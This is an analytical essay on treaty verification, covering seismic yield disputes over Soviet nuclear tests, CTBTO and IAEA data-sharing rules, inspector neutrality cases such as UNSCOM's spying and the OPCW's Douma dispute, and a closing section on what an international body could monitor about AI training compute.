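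Neither side's forecasts held up well. Carl Romney, an American seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the true number was close to zero. Soviet experts wrongly argued that setting off an explosion in a large cavity, known as decoupling, would not weaken the signal and might even strengthen it. The American theory predicted a reduction of up to 300 times, more than four times the largest reduction on record.

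Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly favoured a test ban, presented the decoupling theory together with Albert Latter, who opposed one. This suggests that the scientists did not only speak for their governments.

### The Nevada formula

The 1963 treaty left both powers free to test underground. In 1974 they signed another treaty that limited each underground test to 150 kilotons. Both said they would observe it from 1976, although neither ratified it until 1990. Monitors now had to estimate how large each explosion had been, and the American estimates depended on the rock under Nevada.

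American analysts measured the P waves of Soviet tests at stations outside the Soviet Union. They converted the magnitudes of these waves into yields with a formula based on explosions in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle beneath both places is hot and absorbs P waves. The mantle beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits them strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same yield.

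The formula already applied to the North Korean tests, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, comes from the Soviet site. It gives a magnitude of 6.08 for a legal explosion of 150 kilotons. Suppose that the same explosion in Nevada would measure 0.35 less. An analyst who applied the Nevada line to the Soviet signal would then calculate

log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 4.10) / 0.75 ≈ 2.64, so Y ≈ 440 kilotons

A state that tested exactly at the limit would therefore appear to have exceeded it by a factor of three. The table shows the apparent yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test under different corrections.

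| Correction the analyst applies | Estimate if the true difference is 0.35 | Estimate if the true difference is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 kt | 600 kt |
| 0.20 | 240 kt | 320 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 110 kt | 150 kt |

Early signs of this problem had already appeared. In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, and Soviet scientists reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Latter did not believe them, but Richards and Zavales consider the claim about right. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

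When the limit took effect in 1976, AFTAC, the US Air Force unit that looks for nuclear explosions, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that AFTAC's scientific review panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but that it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate a Soviet test. If analysts corrected by 0.45 magnitude units when the true difference was 0.35, an illegal test of about 200 kilotons would look legal. But the low correction made legal tests look like violations, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches.

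Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the official correction as 0.2. To estimate the true difference, they calculated two yields for each of 33 Soviet explosions, one from P waves and one from surface waves, which the hot mantle hardly weakens. The two sets matched best with a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Arrival times that Soviet seismologists had published for a station at Semipalatinsk also supported the 0.45 figure.

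Even with that correction, the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. The random error in that average was 5 to 10 kilotons, too small to explain the excess over the treaty limit, so either the formula was slightly off or the tests were slightly too large. The treaty allowed for one or two small accidental breaches a year.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that Soviet testing did exceed the limit and that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow. Even if that was the motive, Defense Department researchers had demonstrated in the early 1970s that the sites differed. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either, since Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban. But scientists at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory with an interest in continued testing, had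 interpreted the data much as Evernden and Marsh did.

Officials also misused the uncertainty in the estimates. American estimates were accurate to a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test would have only a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a cheat could not count on the error to hide it.

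Analysts could also reduce the random error by combining independent methods. If each method has an uncertainty factor of 2, combining Z of them reduces the factor to 2^(1/√Z), which is about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. The three methods could use P waves, surface waves and Lg waves, which travel along the Earth's crust. Stations inside the Soviet Union would record Lg waves best.

The treaty had included a way to avoid the dispute. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests at each geologically distinct site, which would have shown how the rock there affected the seismic signal. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the US Senate twice failed to complete, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

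### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In 1979 the United States offered to install a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and American export controls prevented the US government from supplying the equipment.

A private organisation succeeded where the government had not. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three stations around each country's main test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that researchers from American universities set up the first station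 in Kazakhstan on 9 July. Cochran (1990) writes in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that Soviet and American scientists ran the stations together. Neither side therefore had sole control of the instruments.

The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so at first the stations had no nuclear explosions to record. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test the stations. A station 255 kilometres away clearly recorded a chemical explosion of only ten tons. The Lop Nur signal of 2020 was similarly strong, but the usable station was almost three times as far away.

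The US government had treated it as unlikely that the Soviet government would accept American instruments near its most secret explosions, but the project showed that it would. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 more stations. The White House rejected the plan, and a senior defence official told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet explosions. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the Geological Survey took over the work with the Soviet Academy. By 1993 they had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia. One of the 11 was at Norilsk, where the test-ban network also has a station.

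The two governments then measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. They agreed to it because they disagreed about how to verify the 150-kiloton treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists watched an American test in Nevada, and on 14 September Americans watched a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk.

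The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface measure how quickly it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from this rate and the properties of the rock. For a 150-kiloton explosion, a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

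In Nevada, CORRTEX measurements gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, above the legal limit, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had estimated 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The US government said the test was within the limit, and it probably was, because a method accurate to about 30% can easily give 160 for a 140-kiloton explosion. American officials now had to explain why an estimate above the limit need not mean a violation, as Soviet officials had been doing since 1976.

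After the second test, the White House said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Defense Department, wrote that some officials also valued the method because it was useless for detecting secret tests, so time spent on it held off demands for a complete ban.

In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some. Later that year the two sides agreed that either method could be used under the treaty, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making the agreement possible. The experiment did give both governments a shared set of numbers, but the seismic case against the accusations was already strong in 1977,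 so relations between the two countries probably mattered at least as much.

The new openness did not extend to the public. Cochran complained that the US government kept the experiment's results and the yields of five earlier Soviet tests classified, although the Soviet government did not object to their release. In 1989 Soviet scientists published a list of 96 old tests, many with yields. A Norwegian array had recorded Lg waves from four of these tests, and the yields estimated from the recordings all agreed with the published ones to within 30%.

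### Practising on shared data

While governments argued about yields, another set of scientists, the Group of Scientific Experts, was working out how to exchange seismic recordings. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the group in 1976, and it met for 20 years. Its first job was to plan how seismic stations and data centres around the world could exchange data in good time, and what that would require and cost. A report to the Conference on Disarmament from around the time of the second trial lists participants from the Soviet Union, the United States, Iran and Pakistan, among others.

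The group ran three worldwide trials, each of which shared more of the original evidence:

- In 1984 countries mainly exchanged lists of measurements that their own staff had made, such as arrival times and amplitudes, as Console, in *The GSE Story*, describes. A country that doubted another's figures could not examine the recording behind them.
- In 1991 they also exchanged the recordings of detected signals, and experimental data centres in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra processed the results.
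- From 1995 stations sent data continuously to one prototype centre near Washington, which became the model for the international centre in Vienna.

Because countries shared the recordings, they no longer had to accept each other's interpretation of them. Experts who disagreed could look at the same waveforms, as they had in 1959, but they now had common procedures and years of practice. They were also preparing a system for a treaty that did not yet exist, so no government's compliance was being judged.

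Ringdal (1996), who had been the group's scientific secretary, credited it with making seismic monitoring the most advanced of the test ban's four monitoring technologies. He may be biased, but the stations the group designed and tested are much of the evidence for his view. Other fields have tried to copy the group. VERTIC (2019), a London institute that studies verification, consulted governments on a similar one for nuclear disarmament. The parallel is imperfect because states can share seismic recordings far more freely than measurements of warheads.

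### Who receives what from Vienna

The test-ban treaty gives every member state equal access to all the network's data, raw or processed, and the Preparatory Commission already gives signatories the same access. A national data centre can receive the recordings as they arrive, the automatic event lists and the analysts' bulletins. It can then recalculate an event's location and magnitude itself. The CTBTO supplies free software and training, because many countries have few seismologists.

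Under the treaty's protocol, member states are responsible for judging the nature of any event, and the International Data Centre's products must not prejudge it. The Centre's staff do apply standard screening criteria to produce a list without events that look clearly natural, and a state may set its own criteria. A state can also ask the staff to help identify a particular event, but the result counts as that state's analysis, even though all the other states may see it.

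The CTBTO has come closest to giving a verdict on North Korea's nuclear tests, where one was least needed because North Korea had announced them. Over Lop Nur, China's test site, it kept to the rule that member states decide what the data mean.

Once the treaty is in force, an Executive Council of 51 member states will vote on requests for an inspection, and 30 must vote in favour. But the treaty leaves unclear much of what should happen between a suspicious signal and that vote. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) suggests that signatories should settle what the Council and the technical staff would do when a state asks another for an explanation. It argues from experience with the chemical and biological weapons treaties that formal requests are very public, and that states find it easier to build confidence in private.

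States with equal access to the data did not contribute equally to the network. China signed the treaty on the day it opened in 1996, but the CTBTO certified the first station in China, a radionuclide station at Lanzhou, only in December 2016. It had certified four more by early 2018, including the seismic stations at Lanzhou and Hailar. China could therefore use the network's data on the first five North Korean tests before any of its own stations were certified. Because the treaty was not in force, China was not obliged to move faster.

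People outside governments have less access. A scientist usually needs permission from a national data centre or a contract with the CTBTO that limits how the data may be used and shared. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, member states agreed to send data from some stations to tsunami warning centres. Outside analysts can still do useful work. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* reanalyses the network's data for the day of the alleged Lop Nur test.

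These limits on access matter because a government can already check the data but may not want to publish what it finds. University seismologists are more likely to publish, as they did about the Kara Sea event. But wider access would also bring more mistaken claims, since faint signals near a test site would attract amateur analysts.

### What the IAEA keeps to itself

A state that signs a standard safeguards agreement has to show the IAEA its nuclear plants, and in return the agency has to protect the state's commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it on, except to give its Board the information the Board needs to do its job. Other governments therefore get the secretariat's conclusions and, in difficult cases, a report describing the evidence, but not the camera images, the operator's accounts or the laboratory results. The Board can then vote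 on the case, as it did over Iran.

This arrangement has two advantages. Few companies would let inspectors film a centrifuge hall if rival companies' governments could watch the film. A state with no nuclear experts also gets an answer it could not have worked out from the raw data. In March 2003, for example, the agency told the Security Council that the documents on uranium from Niger were forged. A body with the test-ban centre's mandate would have had to hand over the documents and leave each government to judge them.

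The disadvantage of confidentiality is that outsiders have to trust the agency's staff. When Iran accuses the director general of bias, a neutral government cannot repeat the analysis from the raw measurements. It can only consider the agency's record, its methods and Iran's explanations. An inspected state is better placed, because it can challenge a finding with its own plant records. South Africa opened its records and persuaded the inspectors, while North Korea withheld its records. Restricted reports on Iran usually reach journalists on the day the Board gets them, but the evidence behind them stays secret.

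The test-ban centre has the opposite difficulties. Its staff have little power to mislead, because any signatory can expose a mistake or a forged reading. But when two governments disagree, as they have over Lop Nur, nobody in Vienna can tell the others which is right, and a country without seismologists can learn little from the data about which to believe.

The IAEA and the CTBTO could not simply adopt each other's rules. Many host states would refuse to admit the IAEA's inspectors if it shared its raw data. If the CTBTO ruled on whether an event was a nuclear test, a government that disliked the ruling would have a reason to discredit its staff or withhold data from the stations it hosts.

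### Would governments believe the data without their own instruments?

The sharing rules may matter less than they seem to. The United States, Russia and China have their own seismic stations and satellites, and they may accept the network's data only because their own instruments show the same thing. If so, the network mainly serves smaller states, and its design does little to persuade rivals.

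The North Korean tests fit this explanation well, because the governments most concerned had their own recordings. The invasion of Iraq fits it too, since the US government preferred its own intelligence to the inspectors' findings.

The dispute over Soviet yields is harder to explain this way. Both governments had excellent instruments and recorded the same explosions, but they disagreed for 14 years about what the recordings meant. American stations could measure the signal but not how much the Soviet rock had strengthened it. Only Soviet data or a measurement at the site could settle that directly.

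The 2015 Iran deal is also evidence against the explanation. In 2017 Washington, Moscow and Beijing all accepted the IAEA's reports that Iran was keeping to the limits. Satellites cannot measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, so these governments depended on instruments and inspectors inside the plants. Their intelligence agencies may have had sources there, but probably not all of them did.

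In November 2017 the Argentine submarine *San Juan* disappeared in the South Atlantic. Two of the test-ban network's hydroacoustic stations, thousands of kilometres away, had recorded a sound from near its last known position. Argentina had no comparable instruments, but it used the data in its search, and searchers found the wreck in that area a year later. The case shows that a government will rely on the network without being able to check it independently, but Argentina had no opponent in the matter and wanted an answer.

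A better test would need a government that has no instruments of its own for the relevant signal and dislikes what the shared data imply. Such a case is most likely to involve ocean sound or radioactive gas, because far fewer countries monitor these than monitor earthquakes. If the network detected fresh xenon from a suspected test by an ally of Russia or the United States, and no national system had picked it up, the ally's protector would have to accept the reading or dispute it. The xenon from North Korea's 2013 test did not force that choice, because North Korea had announced the test.

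A disagreement between a great power's own instruments and the shared network would be just as informative. The Kara Sea dispute came close, because data from other countries changed the reading of the United States, which has some of the best instruments in the world. But the result cleared Russia and caused Washington only some embarrassment. The Lop Nur case doesn't help separate the two explanations either, because China has not published its own seismometer data.

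## How neutral are the staff, and does it matter?

A government that cannot disprove an unwelcome measurement can still attack the people who made it. Iran has accused the IAEA's inspectors and director general of bias. In the 1990s Iraq accused UN weapons inspectors of spying, and American officials later admitted that the accusation was partly true. The IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) both have staff rules that should make such accusations less plausible.

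### What the rules say

The IAEA's Statute forbids the director general and staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency. Member governments promise not to try to influence them. The CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules* (2023) contain the same ban on outside instructions. Employees may keep their political convictions but must avoid public statements that could cast doubt on their impartiality.

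An honest analyst can cite these rules to refuse an embassy's request for a favour, but they do little to stop a dishonest analyst, who is unlikely to report the request. The rules also allow some ties to home. In exceptional circumstances, the CTBTO can give employees unpaid leave to do temporary technical work for their own governments.

Both organisations have to hire for competence and integrity first, but they should also recruit from as many countries as possible and take account of what each member contributes. A wide mix of nationalities makes it harder for one country's specialists to dominate an office. But few countries train experts in uranium enrichment, which limits the IAEA's choice, and the contributions clause favours the countries that pay most. The CTBTO hires only nationals of its members. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries known to have tested since the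 treaty opened for signature, therefore have no nationals on the staff that would analyse any future test they conduct.

The CTBTO also limits how long staff can stay. It offers contracts of up to three years at a time, and one of its vacancy notices gives a maximum of seven years in total, for the sake of staff rotation and the transfer of knowledge. Rotation keeps any national group from holding on to a key post. It also means an organisation with 325 staff has to replace about 46 a year, even if nobody leaves early. If the CTBTO has applied the limit strictly, none of its current staff worked there when North Korea last tested a nuclear weapon, in September 2017.

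The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the same seven-year limit on staff service. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, blame it for a brain drain. The limit may even weaken independence, because analysts who have to leave will often look for their next job in a ministry or national laboratory at home.

### Refusing an inspector

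A state under safeguards can also refuse individual inspectors. Under the standard agreement, the IAEA needs the state's consent for each inspector it assigns. The state can object at any time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board of Governors. The right to refuse individuals lets a state exclude someone it suspects of spying without shutting out the whole agency.

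In September 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several inspectors, shortly after excluding another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, people with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He conceded that the safeguards agreement permitted the decision.

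Iranian officials gave two different reasons. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, complained that the United States and three European countries had abused the Board for political purposes, according to Nuclear Engineering International. His complaint was about governments, not the inspectors' conduct. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in October that the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas", a charge too vague to check.

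Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, reports that Grossi called the loss of inspectors a "very serious blow" in November and that the Board took no action. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% at the time. The agency could send other inspectors, but they would need time to learn what a particular centrifuge hall normally looks like before they could notice a change. The harm to inspections was therefore real but hard to prove, and without some proof the Board could not easily act.

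The test-ban treaty gives the host state less room to object to inspectors. A state may reject people on the list of possible inspectors in advance, but once notified of an inspection, it cannot reject anyone named to the team. Nationals of the accusing and accused states may not serve on the team.

### The inspectors who carried radio scanners

The worst failure of neutrality happened in Iraq. In 1991 the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM needed specialists quickly, so it borrowed most of them from governments, which kept paying their salaries.

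UNSCOM also needed intelligence from those governments. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as defectors' tips and satellite photographs. Iraq kept moving its equipment out of the inspectors' way, so UNSCOM decided to eavesdrop on the people hiding it.

A *Washington Post* article of January 1999, reproduced by Klevnas in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes how UNSCOM inspectors intercepted coded messages in Iraq. In 1995 Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer working for UNSCOM, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and recorded messages, which analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then decoded. The intelligence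 came too late to catch anyone moving equipment, but it helped explain how Iraq concealed it.

The forces that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons also learned about Saddam's security. Ekeus warned Security Council members about this in early 1997.

In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic receivers that sent the messages to its National Security Agency, and allowed only UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler, and his deputy to see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the Americans supplied partial ones. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government. UNSCOM could not check this, and its officials became so suspicious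 that the Americans arranged for them to visit the agency's headquarters and inspect the raw material.

In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported another operation, which UNSCOM had not approved. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarises the report. In 1996 UNSCOM changed the system that sent pictures to Baghdad from its cameras at Iraqi sites. The American technicians who installed and maintained the new equipment were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that these messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

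The White House would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM, but insisted that all its actions supported the inspectors' work. Ekeus, Butler and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of the operation. If the report was right, the monitoring equipment was used for spying, which is what hosts most fear from a foreign instrument, and UNSCOM, which had installed it, did not know.

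According to reports cited by Arms Control Today, intelligence gathered through UNSCOM also helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq in December 1998. Russia wanted the Security Council to abolish UNSCOM. Iraq had been hiding weapons since 1991, long before anyone brought in scanners, so the spying does not explain why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. But the spying gave other governments a good reason to believe Iraq's complaints.

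### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, became chairman. The plan published by the United Nations (2000) made most of the staff UN employees, with a legal duty to take no instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could accept experts on free loan only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. The UN paid for UNMOVIC from the sale of Iraqi oil, according to the commission's *Basic facts*.

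The plan also changed how governments supplied intelligence. Only Blix and a single office would receive it, and the head of that office would share sensitive material only with people Blix chose. Intelligence had to flow "one-way only", so that inspectors could not collect information for the governments that helped them. This is hard to achieve, because the plan let UNMOVIC ask a supplier for clarification and indicate what would interest it, and an intelligence service would learn something from these requests about what the inspectors knew.

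UNMOVIC's independence left it with less experienced staff than UNSCOM had. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and the rest had to compete with other candidates for the new posts. The Security Council backed the plan unanimously, although the Acronym Institute reported that some members remained uneasy.

Iraq did not let the new inspectors in until November 2002, when the United States was threatening war, so their admission is poor evidence that the staffing rules had reassured the Iraqi government. The reforms did better at preventing another spying scandal, since no comparable one followed.

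### Should inspectors use governments' intelligence?

UNMOVIC's rules protected Iraq against spying but did not improve the tips inspectors received from intelligence services. Blix said in June 2003 that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites these services had recommended, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

Other tips have been much better. Satellite photographs from the United States pointed the IAEA to the suspected waste sites in North Korea, and documents that Israel stole led inspectors to uranium particles in Iran. The agency has no spies, so it would find few hidden sites without such help. The IAEA's Statute says that each member "should" provide information that would be helpful "in the judgement of the member", which leaves governments free to choose what they hand over.

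Governments may hold intelligence back because exposing a violation can also reveal how good their satellites are or who their informant is. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) and an earlier article, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can solve this problem if it can use intelligence without publishing it. They collected data on the intelligence governments gave the IAEA and found that after the agency improved its protection of this material, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

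It is hard to say how much of this was due to the better protection, because the agency made its reforms just after the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War, both of which could also have led governments to share more and some states to give up nuclear projects. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence.

A forgery is often easier to deal with than selective evidence. Agency staff could expose the forged letters about uranium from Niger by checking the names and dates in them, but selective evidence can be entirely true. Suppose that two states each have a secret workshop, and that the governments with the best satellites are hostile to one state and allied to the other. Inspectors receive genuine photographs of the hostile state's workshop, go there and find uranium. They receive no photographs of the ally's workshop, so the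 ally gets a clean report. The outcome is biased even though every inspector acted impartially.

Inspectors can best guard against false intelligence by finding their own physical evidence. Once laboratories had detected uranium in the Iranian samples, nobody had to trust the Israeli documents to believe it was there. But the inspectors' choice of where to look can still be biased. The agency can reduce that bias with commercial satellite images and its own open-source research, which cover allies and rivals alike.

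Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that the use of intelligence helped politicise the agency's method of assessing a state as a whole. American nuclear weapons laboratories had funded some of the related work, and the method became caught up in the rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

### Pressure on the person in charge

Member governments choose the heads of these organisations and can try to remove them. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its director general, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Washington accused Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, of mismanagement. He said the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. A tribunal that hears staff complaints against international organisations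 ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then he had a successor.

The US government also opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei at the IAEA in 2005, after he had contradicted it over Iraq. It gave up when it could not win enough support. The legal protections were similar in both cases, so ElBaradei probably kept his job because other members were willing to defend him.

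His successor, Yukiya Amano of Japan, faced the opposite suspicion. In October 2009, shortly before he took office, the US mission in Vienna reported in a cable that he had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran. WikiLeaks published the cable in 2010. Critics saw it as proof that the agency had lost its independence, and some former officials thought that Amano's 2011 report on possible weapons work in Iran relied too heavily on intelligence from governments. Amano and the agency maintained that its work was impartial.

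Diplomats like to report success, and a newly elected official has reason to flatter the largest contributor, so the cable is weak evidence of what Amano would do. His record is better evidence, since he reported that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal and continued to do so after the United States left it in 2018 and wanted others to abandon it. Even so, Rauf said the perception of closeness to Washington was hard to dispel, particularly when some evidence appeared to support it. He thinks the agency's standing has improved considerably under Rafael Grossi.

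Iran accuses the agency of bias, which Grossi denies. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later assassinated. Outsiders have not been able to authenticate the documents. Israel had other ways to learn the names. The Security Council published several in its sanctions lists, including those of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi in 2007. Iran says Israel killed the two men in 2020 and 2025 respectively. Israel could therefore have identified the scientists without a leak, but this does not rule one out.

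The charge of partiality concerns Grossi's public statements more than the agency's measurements. In November 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna accused him of a double standard in his response to attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026). Argentina also nominated him for UN secretary-general in November 2025, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate for that post. His candidacy therefore gave him the same reason to please Washington, Moscow and Beijing, though critics could cite it as a motive for favoring Washington.

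### The inspectors who disagreed about Douma

In the Iranian case the accusations came from outside the organisation, but at the OPCW some came from its own inspectors. In April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a Syrian town that government forces were besieging. Two yellow gas cylinders lay at the scene. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

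Two months later, an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an experienced inspector, leaked. Henderson argued that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would point towards the rebels. WikiLeaks then published an email in which another inspector complained that managers' edits to an earlier draft misrepresented the evidence. Russia and Syria, whose government the West blamed for the attack, cited both documents as proof of manipulation.

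The OPCW's own inquiry reported in February 2020 that Henderson had not belonged to the investigating team and had played only a minor supporting role. It found that the other inspector had left before the team did most of its analysis. Both men disputed the inquiry's account. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which had also examined the theory that someone staged the scene, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people.

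The later, more detailed work makes the official conclusion more likely to be right. But the OPCW had investigated itself, and it answered the dissenters' technical arguments in full only years after the leak. It could have published Henderson's calculations in 2019 with a reply from the engineers who disagreed with him. Governments could then have compared the arguments instead of deciding whether to trust the managers or the dissenters.

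### Neutral people or neutral procedures?

Procedures can make some kinds of bias difficult even for staff who want to cheat. The IAEA, for example, sends the same coded sample to several laboratories. Suppose that one government could influence three of the 26 outside laboratories. If the agency picked two at random, the chance that the government influenced both would be 3/26 × 2/25, or about 1%. The protection is weaker for specialised work. If only six laboratories could do an analysis and the government influenced two of them, the chance would be 2/6 × 1/5, or about 7%.

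Better procedures would also have helped UNSCOM more than better oaths. Even if the UN had paid the technicians who installed the cameras, they could still have worked secretly for the CIA. Someone independent would have had to open the equipment and compare it with the agreed design to find the antennas hidden inside.

Procedures do less to control judgement. *From Accountants to Detectives* (2020), by the anthropologist Anna Weichselbraun, describes how the reforms of the 1990s gave IAEA inspectors trained to check accounts the work of investigators. An earlier article of hers looks at how staff decide what a broken seal means. A careless forklift driver and a thief can leave the same damage, so staff have to judge intention. Two honest inspectors could judge differently, depending on how much they already trusted the state.

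Teams of mixed nationality may help here, because a colleague from another country can challenge an assumption that everyone from one country shares. The team then needs a way to record disagreement, which the OPCW lacked or did not use well enough in its Douma investigation.

Rival states can use their own inspectors instead of neutral staff. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither group claimed to be neutral, but each government trusted its own inspectors, and the treaty limited what they could see. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international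 organisation 47% of the time, about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Their data cannot test that argument, because they cover which inspectors the treaties provided for, not whether governments believed them. The argument is probably truest for governments that are not party to a dispute and have no inspectors of their own. An American inspector's report from Votkinsk could satisfy Washington, but it would have given Brazil or India little reason to prefer the American account to the Soviet one.

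## What could an AI monitoring body measure?

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from other continents. Training an AI model sends out no comparable signal, so an AI monitoring body would have to work on site, more like the IAEA.

An AI monitoring body could check several physical things, because developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity and need staff. During training, the chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The same chips can then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference. The processing power used for both tasks is called *compute*.

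Inspectors can count the chips used to make a model, but people can copy the data and algorithms that also go into it in seconds. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore centres its proposals on chips. Satellites and intelligence agencies can show how many power stations and data centres a rival is building, but seldom what the chips inside are computing.

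Nuclear safeguards inspectors can find uranium particles on walls and use americium to tell when a batch of plutonium was separated, but an ordinary AI chip keeps no such trace of its past work. The same chip can also train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next, so a monitoring body that knew where every chip was would still not know what the chips were doing.

### Declared and undeclared computing

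Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking the computing that a state declares and finding computing that it has not declared. For declared computing, inspectors would confirm that a model and its outputs came from the computation the operator reported, and that the model, its data and its code have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test. Undeclared computing could take place in known data centres or on hidden chips. The IAEA similarly checks whether a state's nuclear declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so the monitoring would not cover smaller users.

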